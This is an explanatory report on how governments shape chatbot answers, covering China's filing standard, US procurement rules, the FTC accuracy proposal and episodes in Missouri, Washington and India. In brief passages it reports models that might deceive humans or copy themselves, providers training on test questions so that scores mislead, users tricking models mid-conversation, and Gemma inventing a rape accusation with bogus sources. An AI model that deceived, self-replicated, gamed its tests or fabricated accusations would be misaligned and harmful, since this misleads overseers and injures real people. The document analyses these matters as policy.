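Some of the standard's rules cover the chatbot's training data. Before collecting text from a source, such as a website or a public dataset, the provider must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use the source. If six in every hundred articles on a foreign newspaper's site harmed China's image, for example, the provider would have to leave out the other 94 as well. The provider must then filter the text it collects. At least 96% of the training data must be acceptable when people check 4,000 random items, and at least 98% must be acceptable in a software check of at least a tenth of the data.

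During post-training, the people who label examples for safety need written rules on the risks, and a second person must approve every label. The standard recommends retraining the model on questions that tend to produce bad answers, then testing it again.

Officials will find it harder to check training data than answers. They can question a chatbot, but they see the training data mainly through the company's own records. According to Bit Wise, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing thought companies could use forbidden data and conceal it. In the introduction to its translation, CSET also questions whether officials can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

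The 2024 document was stricter than the 2025 standard in some respects. It required a provider that built on another company's model to choose one that had already gone through filing, and the 2025 standard has no such clause. It also called for providers to watch for models that might deceive humans, copy themselves or help to create biological weapons. The drafters of the national standard had dropped that passage by May 2024, leaving mostly requirements about content.

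### An illustrative test

Suppose a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to 1% of the questions in its provider's test bank. The provider draws 1,000 questions at random and has people check the answers. The sample size and pass mark in this example come from the standard.

- Unacceptable answers expected in the sample: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.
- Unacceptable answers allowed: 1,000 × (1 − 0.90) = 100.

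The chatbot scores about 99% against a pass mark of 90%. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the standard deviation of the number of bad answers is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so nearly every sample would contain between 4 and 16 bad answers, far fewer than the 100 allowed.

Suppose a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to 1% of the test questions and to the same share of users' questions. If it answers 10 million questions a day, it would give 10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 unacceptable answers. A chatbot that only just reached the pass mark would give a million.

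The assumption about users' questions is too pessimistic, because most people ask for recipes or help with homework, while the provider writes its test questions to expose risks. If only one conversation in a hundred touched on a sensitive subject, the daily total would fall to 1,000. Filters would stop some of those, since the standard's pass mark applies to the model's output before filtering.

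Other things push the real figure up. A conversation usually contains several answers. Some users try to trick the model, and the draft that Bit Wise studied did not require providers to test for that. A provider may also have trained the model on its own test questions, in which case the score is a poor guide to how the model answers new ones. The officials' own tests help with this last problem because the provider does not know the questions in advance.

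Thomas Tomkyns approved a finished poem, whereas the Chinese regulator approves a chatbot based on its rate of bad answers to a particular set of questions. That rate can change if the questions change or the company updates the model. The standard therefore requires a new safety assessment after every "important" update, but it does not define "important".

### Duties after launch

Even after a chatbot passes the tests, Article 9 of the Measures makes the provider responsible for the chatbot's output, including any bad answers that remain, as the producer of online content. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. In the example, the regulator would have accepted a chatbot that it expected to break the law every day, and the company would have to deal with each violation it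 found.

The provider must also watch for users who use the chatbot for illegal activities. It must act against them, for example with a warning or a suspension, keep the records and report them. Under the 2024 document, a provider had to take measures such as suspension after a user had entered illegal or unhealthy text three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each provider set its own limit, which it must announce. Providers also need staff to monitor the quality of the answers and a way for the public to complain. They must display the filed model's name and number where users can see them.

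Models that run on a phone or laptop are harder to supervise, because the user's questions may never reach the company's servers. The standard therefore requires the device itself to check the model's answers against a list of keywords, which it updates whenever it connects to the internet, and to keep safety logs that it can upload or export. These rules matter to companies such as Apple, whose Apple Intelligence completed a filing for iPads and laptops as well as phones in November 2026, according to a headline listed in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

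### Penalties and enforcement

The Measures set no fines of their own. Article 21 refers officials to other laws, chiefly those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws provide no penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Offenders may also face police penalties or prosecution.

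App stores do some of the enforcement, so developers who have never dealt with the regulator can still lose their Chinese customers in a day. On July 31, 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. Xie and Zhao (2023) report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that it told the developers they lacked the licences required to operate in China. The operator based the removals on earlier rules on synthetic media, not on the Measures.

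A larger campaign began in April 2026. Its targets included platforms with weak filters and companies that had not filed or registered their models. By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua gives one total for all violations, including missing labels on AI-generated images, so it is unclear how many products officials removed for lack of approval.

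The agency's examples of how companies responded are more informative. Huawei added a check for filing numbers to its app store. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, built a system to catch users who reverse their apparent intention partway through a conversation, a trick that simple test questions miss. Officials in Zhejiang province ordered companies to retest their models frequently. So regulators ask for more than the standard requires, and they can make further demands after a company has its filing number.

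### Chatbots that imitate people

On April 10, 2026, the regulator and four other government bodies issued separate rules for chatbots that act as companions. The rules took effect on July 15. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they apply to services that simulate a person's character and way of speaking to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, factual questions, work assistants, education and research. Companies covered by the new rules must still comply with the 2023 Measures.

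Article 8 repeats the political bans and adds "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. It also forbids conduct that book licensers never had to consider. A chatbot may not flatter its users excessively, make them emotionally dependent, manipulate them into unreasonable decisions, or encourage suicide or self-harm. Providers may not offer children virtual relatives or romantic partners, and they need a guardian's consent to offer any other service of this kind to a child under 14. After two hours of continuous use, the chatbot must remind the user of the time.

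Many people who oppose political censorship would support the protections for children, but the rules make it hard to have one without the other because the same safety assessment and the same officials cover both. A company must submit the assessment to the provincial office before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Provincial offices review the reports in writing once a year. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing before listing it.

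Fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,500 to $15,000, for companies that refuse to correct a violation or commit a serious one. They can reach 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm. A large provider could easily pay these fines, but an order to close the service would be a serious penalty.

Around the time the rules took effect, the operators of three of China's largest chatbots, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, announced that they were suspending the chatbots' AI agent features, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Xinhua does not say that the rules caused the suspensions. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted one service offering human-like interaction among the 133 that completed filing in September and October 2026.

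## Purchasing rules and official pressure

Companies do not need a filing number to release a chatbot in the United States. The federal government still influences what chatbots say, because it is a very large customer and its officials can make trouble for the companies that sell them. Neither purchasing rules nor official pressure forbids a chatbot from giving a particular answer. A vendor that dislikes the government's terms can sell to other customers, and a company can ignore an angry letter from an official.

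### The two principles

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which limits the language models that federal agencies may buy. Its text, in the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows them only models "developed in accordance with" two principles:

1. Truth-seeking. Models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory".
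2. Ideological neutrality. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them.

DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) is the only dogma the order names. The order defines it broadly, to include distorting facts about race or sex but also "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism".

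The order's examples of bias include a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in its pictures, and a model's answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first principle easily covers the Vikings, because historians know roughly what they looked like. It doesn't help with the second example, because that answer, which most people would find absurd, is a bad moral judgment that no historical record can refute.

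The two principles can also conflict. Suppose a civil servant asks a chatbot why employers call back some applicants more often than others. A truthful answer should report what researchers have found, including that some explain their findings by unconscious bias. An official could object that offering this explanation unprompted favours a dogma listed in the order, but omitting it would make the account of the research incomplete. The order does not settle which principle comes first. China's Article 4 has a similar conflict between accuracy and the nation's image, though an American vendor risks only its federal business.

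The neutrality principle is less strict because it exempts judgments that users can readily find. Section 4 of the order tells the budget office to let vendors satisfy the principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A developer could therefore keep a political slant in its model if it was open about the slant.

### What vendors must disclose

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, turned the order into instructions for agencies on December 11, 2025. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must request four things whenever they invite bids for a language model:

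- the developer's policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card, which is a document that typically summarises the training process, known risks and test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Most large developers already publish nearly all of this. An agency that wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the chatbot, may also ask how the developer trained the model to give factual answers. It may ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as those using paired political questions. A vendor that resells another company's model may have to describe any filters or instructions it has added.

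The agency may also ask whether anyone changed the model to comply with the rules of "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". A developer that had trained its model to pass China's filing tests would have to disclose that. Read literally, the phrase also covers American states.

Under the memorandum, agencies should avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers set in training that determine a model's answers. The memorandum sets no passing score and contains no test questions. Each agency decides from the documents whether a model is truthful and neutral enough.

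New contracts must include terms on compliance with the principles. Agencies must also add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, before extending them at the latest. They should label the disclosure requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default. Under the order, the vendor must then pay the cost of removing the model if it had a reasonable period to fix the problem. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) that a vendor that fails to meet a material requirement could also face a ban on federal contracts or liability under the False Claims Act, the law against cheating the government on payments.

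M-26-04 does not apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there. Agencies also don't have to apply it to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, or to AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own paperwork. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

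### The contract clause of 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy through, published a draft clause for AI contracts on March 6, 2026. The government had just stopped buying from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after a dispute over whether agencies could use them for any lawful purpose. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls this a "very public breakup". The draft clause dealt with both the uses of AI models, which were the subject of the dispute, and their answers, which are the subject of the executive order.

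GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) barred models from refusing requests because of their vendors' "discretionary policies". It also banned developers from encoding partisan judgments, and it dropped the order's exception for judgments that users could see.

The government could test a model at any time for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", using questions it did not have to reveal, so a vendor might fail without knowing what the questions were. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, as it does in the Chinese officials' own tests. But the law firm Baker Botts objected that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. It pointed out that companies are increasingly expected to test for demographic bias under some state laws, and that federal officials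 might treat the same tests as ideology.

GSA revised the draft in June and again in the autumn:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles, with DEI named as a dogma | To ensure that the model follows both principles, with DEI no longer named | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
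| When the government may suspend the model | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| What the vendor pays if the agency terminates the contract and removes the model | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped costs, and only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem | At most 25% of the value of the affected order |

The June version softened the penalties. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the government would also have had to explain the basis for its finding, and that vendors could withhold trade secrets and model weights. GSA also removed the ban on refusals, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*.

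Vendors still objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), an article on the trade site FedScoop, reports that GSA had received more than 75 comments by August. Palantir, which supplies software that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. A coalition of contractors wrote that companies in this position cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Their objection is reasonable, because a reseller can add a system prompt but cannot redo the developer's post-training.

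The final clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, removed almost all of the duty of neutrality. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA deleted the ban on encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most mentions of the "unbiased AI principles". Under the cap on removal costs, a vendor with a $2 million order could owe at most $500,000. Vendors must tell the government within seven days about any material change that materially increases bias in a model's answers or makes them less truthful.

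Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the changes with "Hallelujah" in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, and thought they showed how unworkable the requirement had been. But the government kept its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not define. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing for bias but worried that an official could decide that certain content was ideological and refuse to work with the company on that basis. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thought even "accuracy" and "objectivity" left officials some room to coerce a vendor, though much less than before.

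None of these articles mentions a vendor that lost a contract because its model gave an ideological answer. The clause was only a few weeks old when the last article appeared, and an agency that quietly chose a different model would leave little evidence of why.

### Whether a buyer may choose

The order anticipates the objection that it regulates speech. It says the federal government should be "hesitant" to regulate how AI models work in the private market, but is obligated not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

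There is a serious argument that a government may set conditions on the chatbots it buys. A tax office needs a chatbot that gets tax law right, so it has to compare models by some standard. A law firm or hospital would set conditions too. If a bank may ask for a chatbot that stays out of politics, it seems odd to deny the same choice to a government department whose staff serve people of every party. The vendor can also refuse the terms and keep its other customers, which a London printer in 1662 could not do.

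Vendors usually sell the same model to the government and to the public, as Crowell & Moring point out in their alert on M-26-04. The U.S. government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, so its conditions can change products that other people use. Crowell & Moring call the memorandum the federal government's "most significant regulation yet of AI", although it forbids no model.

The strength of this reply depends on whether the vendor changes the system prompt or the model's post-training. A vendor can write a separate system prompt for federal users in an afternoon and leave the public's version unchanged. M-26-04 accommodates this by letting agencies request tools for adding their own instructions to a model. Post-training is more expensive. A company that retrained its model to satisfy federal tests would have to maintain and test two models or give everyone the federal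 one, and many companies would choose the second option because it is cheaper.

The order's wording seems to call for the more expensive change, since it covers models "developed" according to the principles and forbids developers to encode certain judgments. A condition on only the answers federal employees receive would be easier to defend as a buyer's choice. The final GSA clause falls between the two. It covers how a vendor must "design, train, and configure" its model, but it requires only reasonable efforts, and a vendor could argue that a good system prompt is enough.

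### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

In *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, the Missouri Attorney General's Office announced that it had written to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. American Thinker's *‘Show us the code’* (2025) dates the announcement to July 9, 2025. The companies' chatbots had been asked to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism", and ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had put Donald Trump last. Attorney General Andrew Bailey thought the ranking could not be right, because Trump had moved the US embassy to Jerusalem and signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states.

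Bailey demanded that the companies explain whether they had coached their models to treat political views differently. He also demanded all internal records of how they selected or censored inputs, which for a language model could cover almost everything about its training. He did not order the companies to change the ranking.

He relied on two laws. The Missouri Merchandising Practices Act lets him investigate deceptive business practices, and he argued that the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral while supplying "propaganda". He also warned that they might lose the federal "safe harbor" that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. That protection may or may not cover text a company's own model writes, but courts would have to decide that, and a state attorney general can't take the protection away.

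The deception argument is weak on these facts. A ranking of presidents by antisemitism depends on which actions count and how much weight each gets, so it is hard to see how a court could find it false. Bailey would have had a better case if a company had secretly instructed its model to mark Trump down while advertising it as impartial. The Federal Trade Commission later proposed a similar theory of deception for the whole country. Bailey's demand for records looks like an attempt to find out whether a company had done this, but the announcement offered no evidence of it. The announcement also accused Gemini of "radical rhetoric" about the country's founders without giving an example.

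Platformer, a technology newsletter, asked OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft about the letters for its column *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. The companies either declined to comment or did not reply. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that letters like these don't have to succeed in court. An attorney general who wanted to shame a company into changing its policies could use internal emails in which employees mock conservatives.

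### Senator Blackburn and Gemma

The complaint against Google's Gemma was much stronger, because the model had produced a false accusation about a living person. When asked whether Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been accused of rape, Gemma said that a relationship with a state trooper during a 1987 campaign had involved prescription drugs and "non-consensual acts". Blackburn's campaign took place in 1998. According to *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), a release from Blackburn's office that reprints a TechCrunch report, no such trooper or accusation existed, and the links Gemma gave as evidence led to error pages and unrelated articles.

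Blackburn had already questioned Google about Gemma at a Senate hearing in late October 2025, over false claims about the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, replied that such fabrications were a known problem and that the company was "working hard to mitigate them". According to Mchangama's *How to fight back against government censorship of chatbots*, she responded, "Well, then you need to shut it down." She then wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calling the story about her defamatory and accusing the company of bias against conservatives.

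Miller (2025), in *Senate Republican demands Google shut down AI model over false rape allegation*, reported the letter on October 31. That night Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. Google said that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, and that it had never meant the model for consumers. Software companies could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface.

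Blackburn was not satisfied, and in a second letter on November 21 she told Google, "Shut your AI models down completely until you can control them." She noted that Gemma's weights had already gone into hundreds of other applications, so removing the model from one website did not contain it. *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), from the senator's office, also reports that Google's main chatbot, Gemini, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. Blackburn concluded that Google knew how to prevent the problem and had released Gemma without the safeguards. Her inference is reasonable, although one good answer doesn't prove that Gemini never invents crimes.

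Mchangama, who runs a free-speech organisation, treats the episode as an example of governments pressuring companies to censor chatbots. But false allegations of rape are not among the speech that the law protects most strongly, and a newspaper that printed this one would have had to withdraw it. His criticism applies better to the size of Blackburn's demand. She asked Google to shut down every model, including for users who wanted help with recipes or code, when she could have asked it to correct a false answer about her. Her charge of political bias also went beyond the evidence, since a model that invents facts can invent them about anybody.

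Google did far less than she demanded. The timing suggests that her letter prompted its response, but Google had its own reasons to stop people who weren't developers from using a developer model to look up facts, and Starbuck was already suing it.

### India and the question about Modi

In February 2024 a journalist asked Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini answered that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", as quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, called the answer a direct violation of the rules for internet intermediaries, the companies that carry other people's content. Tech Policy Press describes the exchange.

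Gemini's sentence was fairly cautious and attributed the criticism of Modi's policies to some experts. Chandrasekhar's complaint was quite different from Blackburn's, since he objected to a chatbot reporting a criticism that experts had actually made.

On March 1, with national elections approaching, his ministry sent companies an advisory requiring them to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to Indian users. They also had to label those models as fallible, show users a pop-up warning and make sure their systems did not threaten the integrity of elections, according to Tech Policy Press and the Internet Governance Project (2024), a research group. The advisory resembled a licensing system, but the government published no procedure for getting a licence. According to the IAPP, a privacy association, the advisory did not define "untested"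 or "Indian Internet", and experts warned that requiring permission would stifle start-ups.

The ministry replaced the advisory on March 15. The new version dropped the permission requirement but still told companies not to let their models help users produce content that the intermediary rules prohibit. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) credits the government with correcting itself quickly. A company deciding how Gemini should answer the next question about Modi might have been less reassured, because the ministry had gone from a minister's complaint about one answer to a nationwide demand for permission in about a week.

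Google did not apologise publicly but conceded that Gemini was not always reliable on politics and current events. That March it also began blocking Gemini from answering election questions in India. It had planned similar limits for other countries' elections, so the row over Modi cannot be the only reason.

### What a company can take to court

Like any contractor, a vendor that loses a federal contract can dispute the termination, or protest if the agency broke its own rules in choosing a competitor. The executive order adds no other remedy, because Section 5 states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Secret tests weaken the existing remedies, since a vendor can hardly show that a test was unfair without seeing the questions.

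A vendor could also challenge a purchasing rule on constitutional grounds. In 2013 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make American organisations adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of funding to fight AIDS abroad. The government may choose which speech it funds, but it may not use the money to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme. On that reasoning, a rule about the answers that federal employees get would probably survive, while one that forced a company to retrain the model it sells to everyone would be more vulnerable. The vendor would first have to persuade a court that a model's answers count as the vendor's own speech, a question American courts have not settled.

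Companies have a stronger claim against official pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group that accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to drop it because of its views. The Court built on *Bantam Books*, the case about the Rhode Island commission's letters. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that the same rule covers Missouri. Bailey may enforce consumer law, but he may not threaten to use it to change how a company's products describe Trump.

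Senator Blackburn would be harder to sue. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in hearings, and no single senator can fine Google or shut down a model. A court might well see her letters as political criticism that a company is free to reject. In India, the ministry withdrew its demand for permission within two weeks, so a company that sued over it would soon have had little left to challenge.

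Official pressure on a chatbot company may go unchallenged even when there is a good legal claim against it. In Rhode Island the wholesaler gave in, but the publishers whose books he returned went to court, and the NRA sued over pressure on its insurers. A chatbot company that gives in changes its own answers, so there is no separate publisher with a reason to sue. Its users might object, but they would struggle to prove that an official's letter changed the answers they received. Missouri itself had a similar problem when it sued the Biden administration for pressing social networks to remove posts. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed that case in 2024 because Missouri and the other plaintiffs could not show that the federal officials had harmed them.

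The companies have other business with the government. Douek thought the law would matter little if they found it safer to "appease" officials than to fight them. A company that sells models to federal agencies has another reason to appease officials, because the final GSA clause lets the government suspend its model at any time.

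## Deception law as a test of accuracy

The FTC's July 2026 proposal rests on much the same theory as the Missouri attorney general's letters. A provider can avoid the purchasing rules by giving up its federal contracts, but doing so would not exempt it from the proposed policy, because the FTC's deception authority covers most businesses that sell to the American public.

### The order behind the proposal

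The FTC wrote the proposal because President Donald Trump ordered it to. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and an attempt to add the ban to a defence bill also failed. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) describes how Trump then pursued the same goal by executive order. Moriarty, a privacy lawyer, advised the previous FTC chair, Lina Khan, so he is not a neutral observer of her successor.

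Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and called for a bill that would override some of them. It also gave the FTC 90 days to publish a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws requiring "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The order singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, claiming that it could "force AI models to produce false results". The order therefore assumed that the ban overrides some state laws before the FTC had made the legal argument for it.

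The FTC missed the deadline by almost four months. It published its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 1, after a 2–0 vote. The commission had no members from the opposing party to dissent. The public could comment until July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

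A final version would not be a binding rule either. An agency uses a policy statement to tell companies how it reads the law and when it expects to sue, but a court can disagree.

### The FTC's argument

To prove deception, the FTC must normally show that a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, and that it affects something that matters to their decision. In 2025 it used this test against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was right only 53 percent of the time on general text. It has also acted against DoNotPay, which claimed that its chatbot could replace a lawyer.

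The proposal applies the same test to chatbots that make no such precise promise. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the reasoning, which runs as follows:

1. AI companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to do what users ask as faithfully and accurately as technology and resources allow.
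2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect accurate answers and have no reason to suspect a hidden ideological aim.
3. A company that steers its system towards an aim that users did not request and would not expect may be deceiving them.
4. The company can avoid liability by disclosing the aim clearly enough to change what users expect.
5. A company cannot excuse deception by pointing to a state law, and a state law that requires deception gives way to the federal Act.

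The FTC's example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices". A company might also steer its model to comply with a state law. In *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the law firm Steptoe advises companies to consider whether complying in this way could materially affect what users expect from a model's answers.

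The proposal does not cover ordinary hallucinations, the false statements that models invent, though a company could still get into trouble for understating how often they happen. Gemma's invented accusation against Senator Blackburn, though harmful, would therefore probably fall outside the policy unless Google had designed the model to smear conservatives. The policy could also cover a chatbot that never stated a falsehood, if its developer had secretly trained it to mention only the facts that favoured one side.

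Moriarty points out that the legal argument concerns claims about a model, not what the model itself says. A company may make its chatbot as "woke" as it likes unless it promises otherwise. But the FTC also maintains that every provider has made such a promise, at least by implication, so the exception is narrow in practice.

### What users expect from a chatbot

Most people who use a chatbot probably expect it to try to tell the truth. If a company secretly instructed its chatbot to praise one political party, many users would rightly feel cheated. The argument for the proposal is strongest in cases like this, where users cannot see the instructions and would have chosen another product if they had known about them. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, supported the proposal.

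It is harder to show that consumers expect the "best output" in every case. The FTC can find an implied claim from an advertisement alone only if the claim is reasonably clear on its face. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as a survey of how consumers understood the advertisement. In *Sayyed Comments FTC AI Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) objects that the FTC has instead inferred a single industry-wide promise from companies' varied marketing.

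The FTC's own footnotes support him. They quote xAI, which calls its chatbot Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", and Anthropic, which describes Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". Users who want unfiltered answers might well choose a different chatbot from users who want safe ones. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that the FTC cites no survey, study or complaint data about what consumers believe, although it expects companies to have evidence for their advertising claims.

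The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that generally favours light regulation, looked at what providers tell their users. OpenAI says that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and xAI warns users not to rely on Grok's answers as truth. Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic give similar warnings. ICLE concludes that a reasonable consumer would not expect perfect accuracy or complete neutrality. It also thinks a court might dismiss "truth-seeking" as a vague boast that nobody takes literally.

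These warnings protect the companies less than ICLE suggests. They disclose that the model makes mistakes, but they don't disclose that a developer may have slanted the answers on purpose. Few users read the terms of service anyway.

The FTC needs the implied promise because it cannot easily treat silence alone as deceptive. An earlier case against International Harvester concerned hot fuel that could spurt from the tank. FTC staff argued that offering a product implied a basic level of safety, so saying nothing about the danger was deceptive. The commission rejected this argument because treating pure omissions as deceptive would expand the concept "virtually without limits", and relied instead on its separate power over unfair conduct.

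The new theory has few built-in limits. Moriarty observes that users might also reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products without favouring paid partners, or to have learned only from lawfully acquired text. Under the FTC's reasoning, companies would have to meet those expectations too, or disclose clearly that they do not. A later commission with different politics could use the precedent against very different practices.

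### A notice to cure the deception

The FTC would let a company keep a slant that it disclosed, much as the order on federal purchasing does. A single notice might not be enough, though, and it would not help if later advertising suggested that the chatbot simply gave the best possible answer. A sentence "buried in terms of service" would not be enough either. The further the model's aims departed from what users expected, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be. In the FTC's summary, which Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces, the company must make clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect".

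Suppose a developer finds that its model always describes a man when asked to describe a typical engineer, and retrains it to vary the description. The developer may believe that the new answers are more accurate, because many engineers are women, but an FTC lawyer could see the change as an undisclosed pursuit of equity. To be safe, the developer would have to announce that it puts some other goal ahead of accuracy. The developer believes that statement is false, so a notice meant to prevent deception might mislead users.

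Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF raise this objection on constitutional grounds. They accept that the government may be able to make companies disclose plain facts, such as the text of a system prompt. They consider the proposed notice a worse kind of compelled speech, because a company would have to declare an ideological motive in terms the FTC found adequate. The FTC does not specify what the notice must say, so a company would learn that its wording was inadequate only when the FTC objected.

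Arnold & Porter note that the proposal leaves open whether a provider could simply state that it designs its answers to comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law. They also point to businesses that adapt someone else's model for their own customers. Such a business could face an FTC inquiry over a slant that the original developer introduced and it cannot remove.

### The newspaper comparison

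Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask the FTC to imagine the same policy for newspapers. In their example, an agency announces that newspapers have promised to report the truth and that readers rely on the promise. It then requires any paper that puts an undisclosed ideology ahead of accuracy to change its editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer. The groups think nobody would accept this as consumer protection.

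The FTC would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter expect, that it is policing misleading commercial statements, not editorial judgment. The law has long treated the two differently. ICLE, which opposes much of the proposal, agrees that the FTC may pursue specific false claims in advertising.

Whether the reply works depends on what the FTC has to prove. If a newspaper advertised that restaurants never pay for its reviews but secretly took their money, the FTC could prove deception from the bank records without judging the food. Similarly, if a provider advertised that it gave its chatbot no political instructions but had told it to favour Republicans, the FTC could prove deception from the system prompt without taking a position on Republicans. The newspaper comparison fails in such cases because a newspaper could be liable too.

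Suppose a newspaper calls itself accurate and gives more space to police misconduct than to burglary. To call this deceptive, the FTC would need a view of how much space each subject deserves. The example about "historical injustices" raises the same problem, because a developer might retrain a model to correct errors it learned from its training text. If most of that text repeated a discredited account of a massacre, the developer would have to steer the model away from it to make the model more accurate. The FTC could establish from documents that the developer had changed the answers, but it would have to make a judgment about history to decide whether the change had distorted them.

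The implied promise makes this second kind of case much more likely. The FTC holds that even a company that never advertised neutrality has promised the best output, and the FTC cannot tell whether a chatbot fell short of that promise without deciding what the best output was. Purnell and Thierer (2026) make a similar argument in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They argue that to enforce the policy, the government would have to compare each company's stated ideology with its model's answers.

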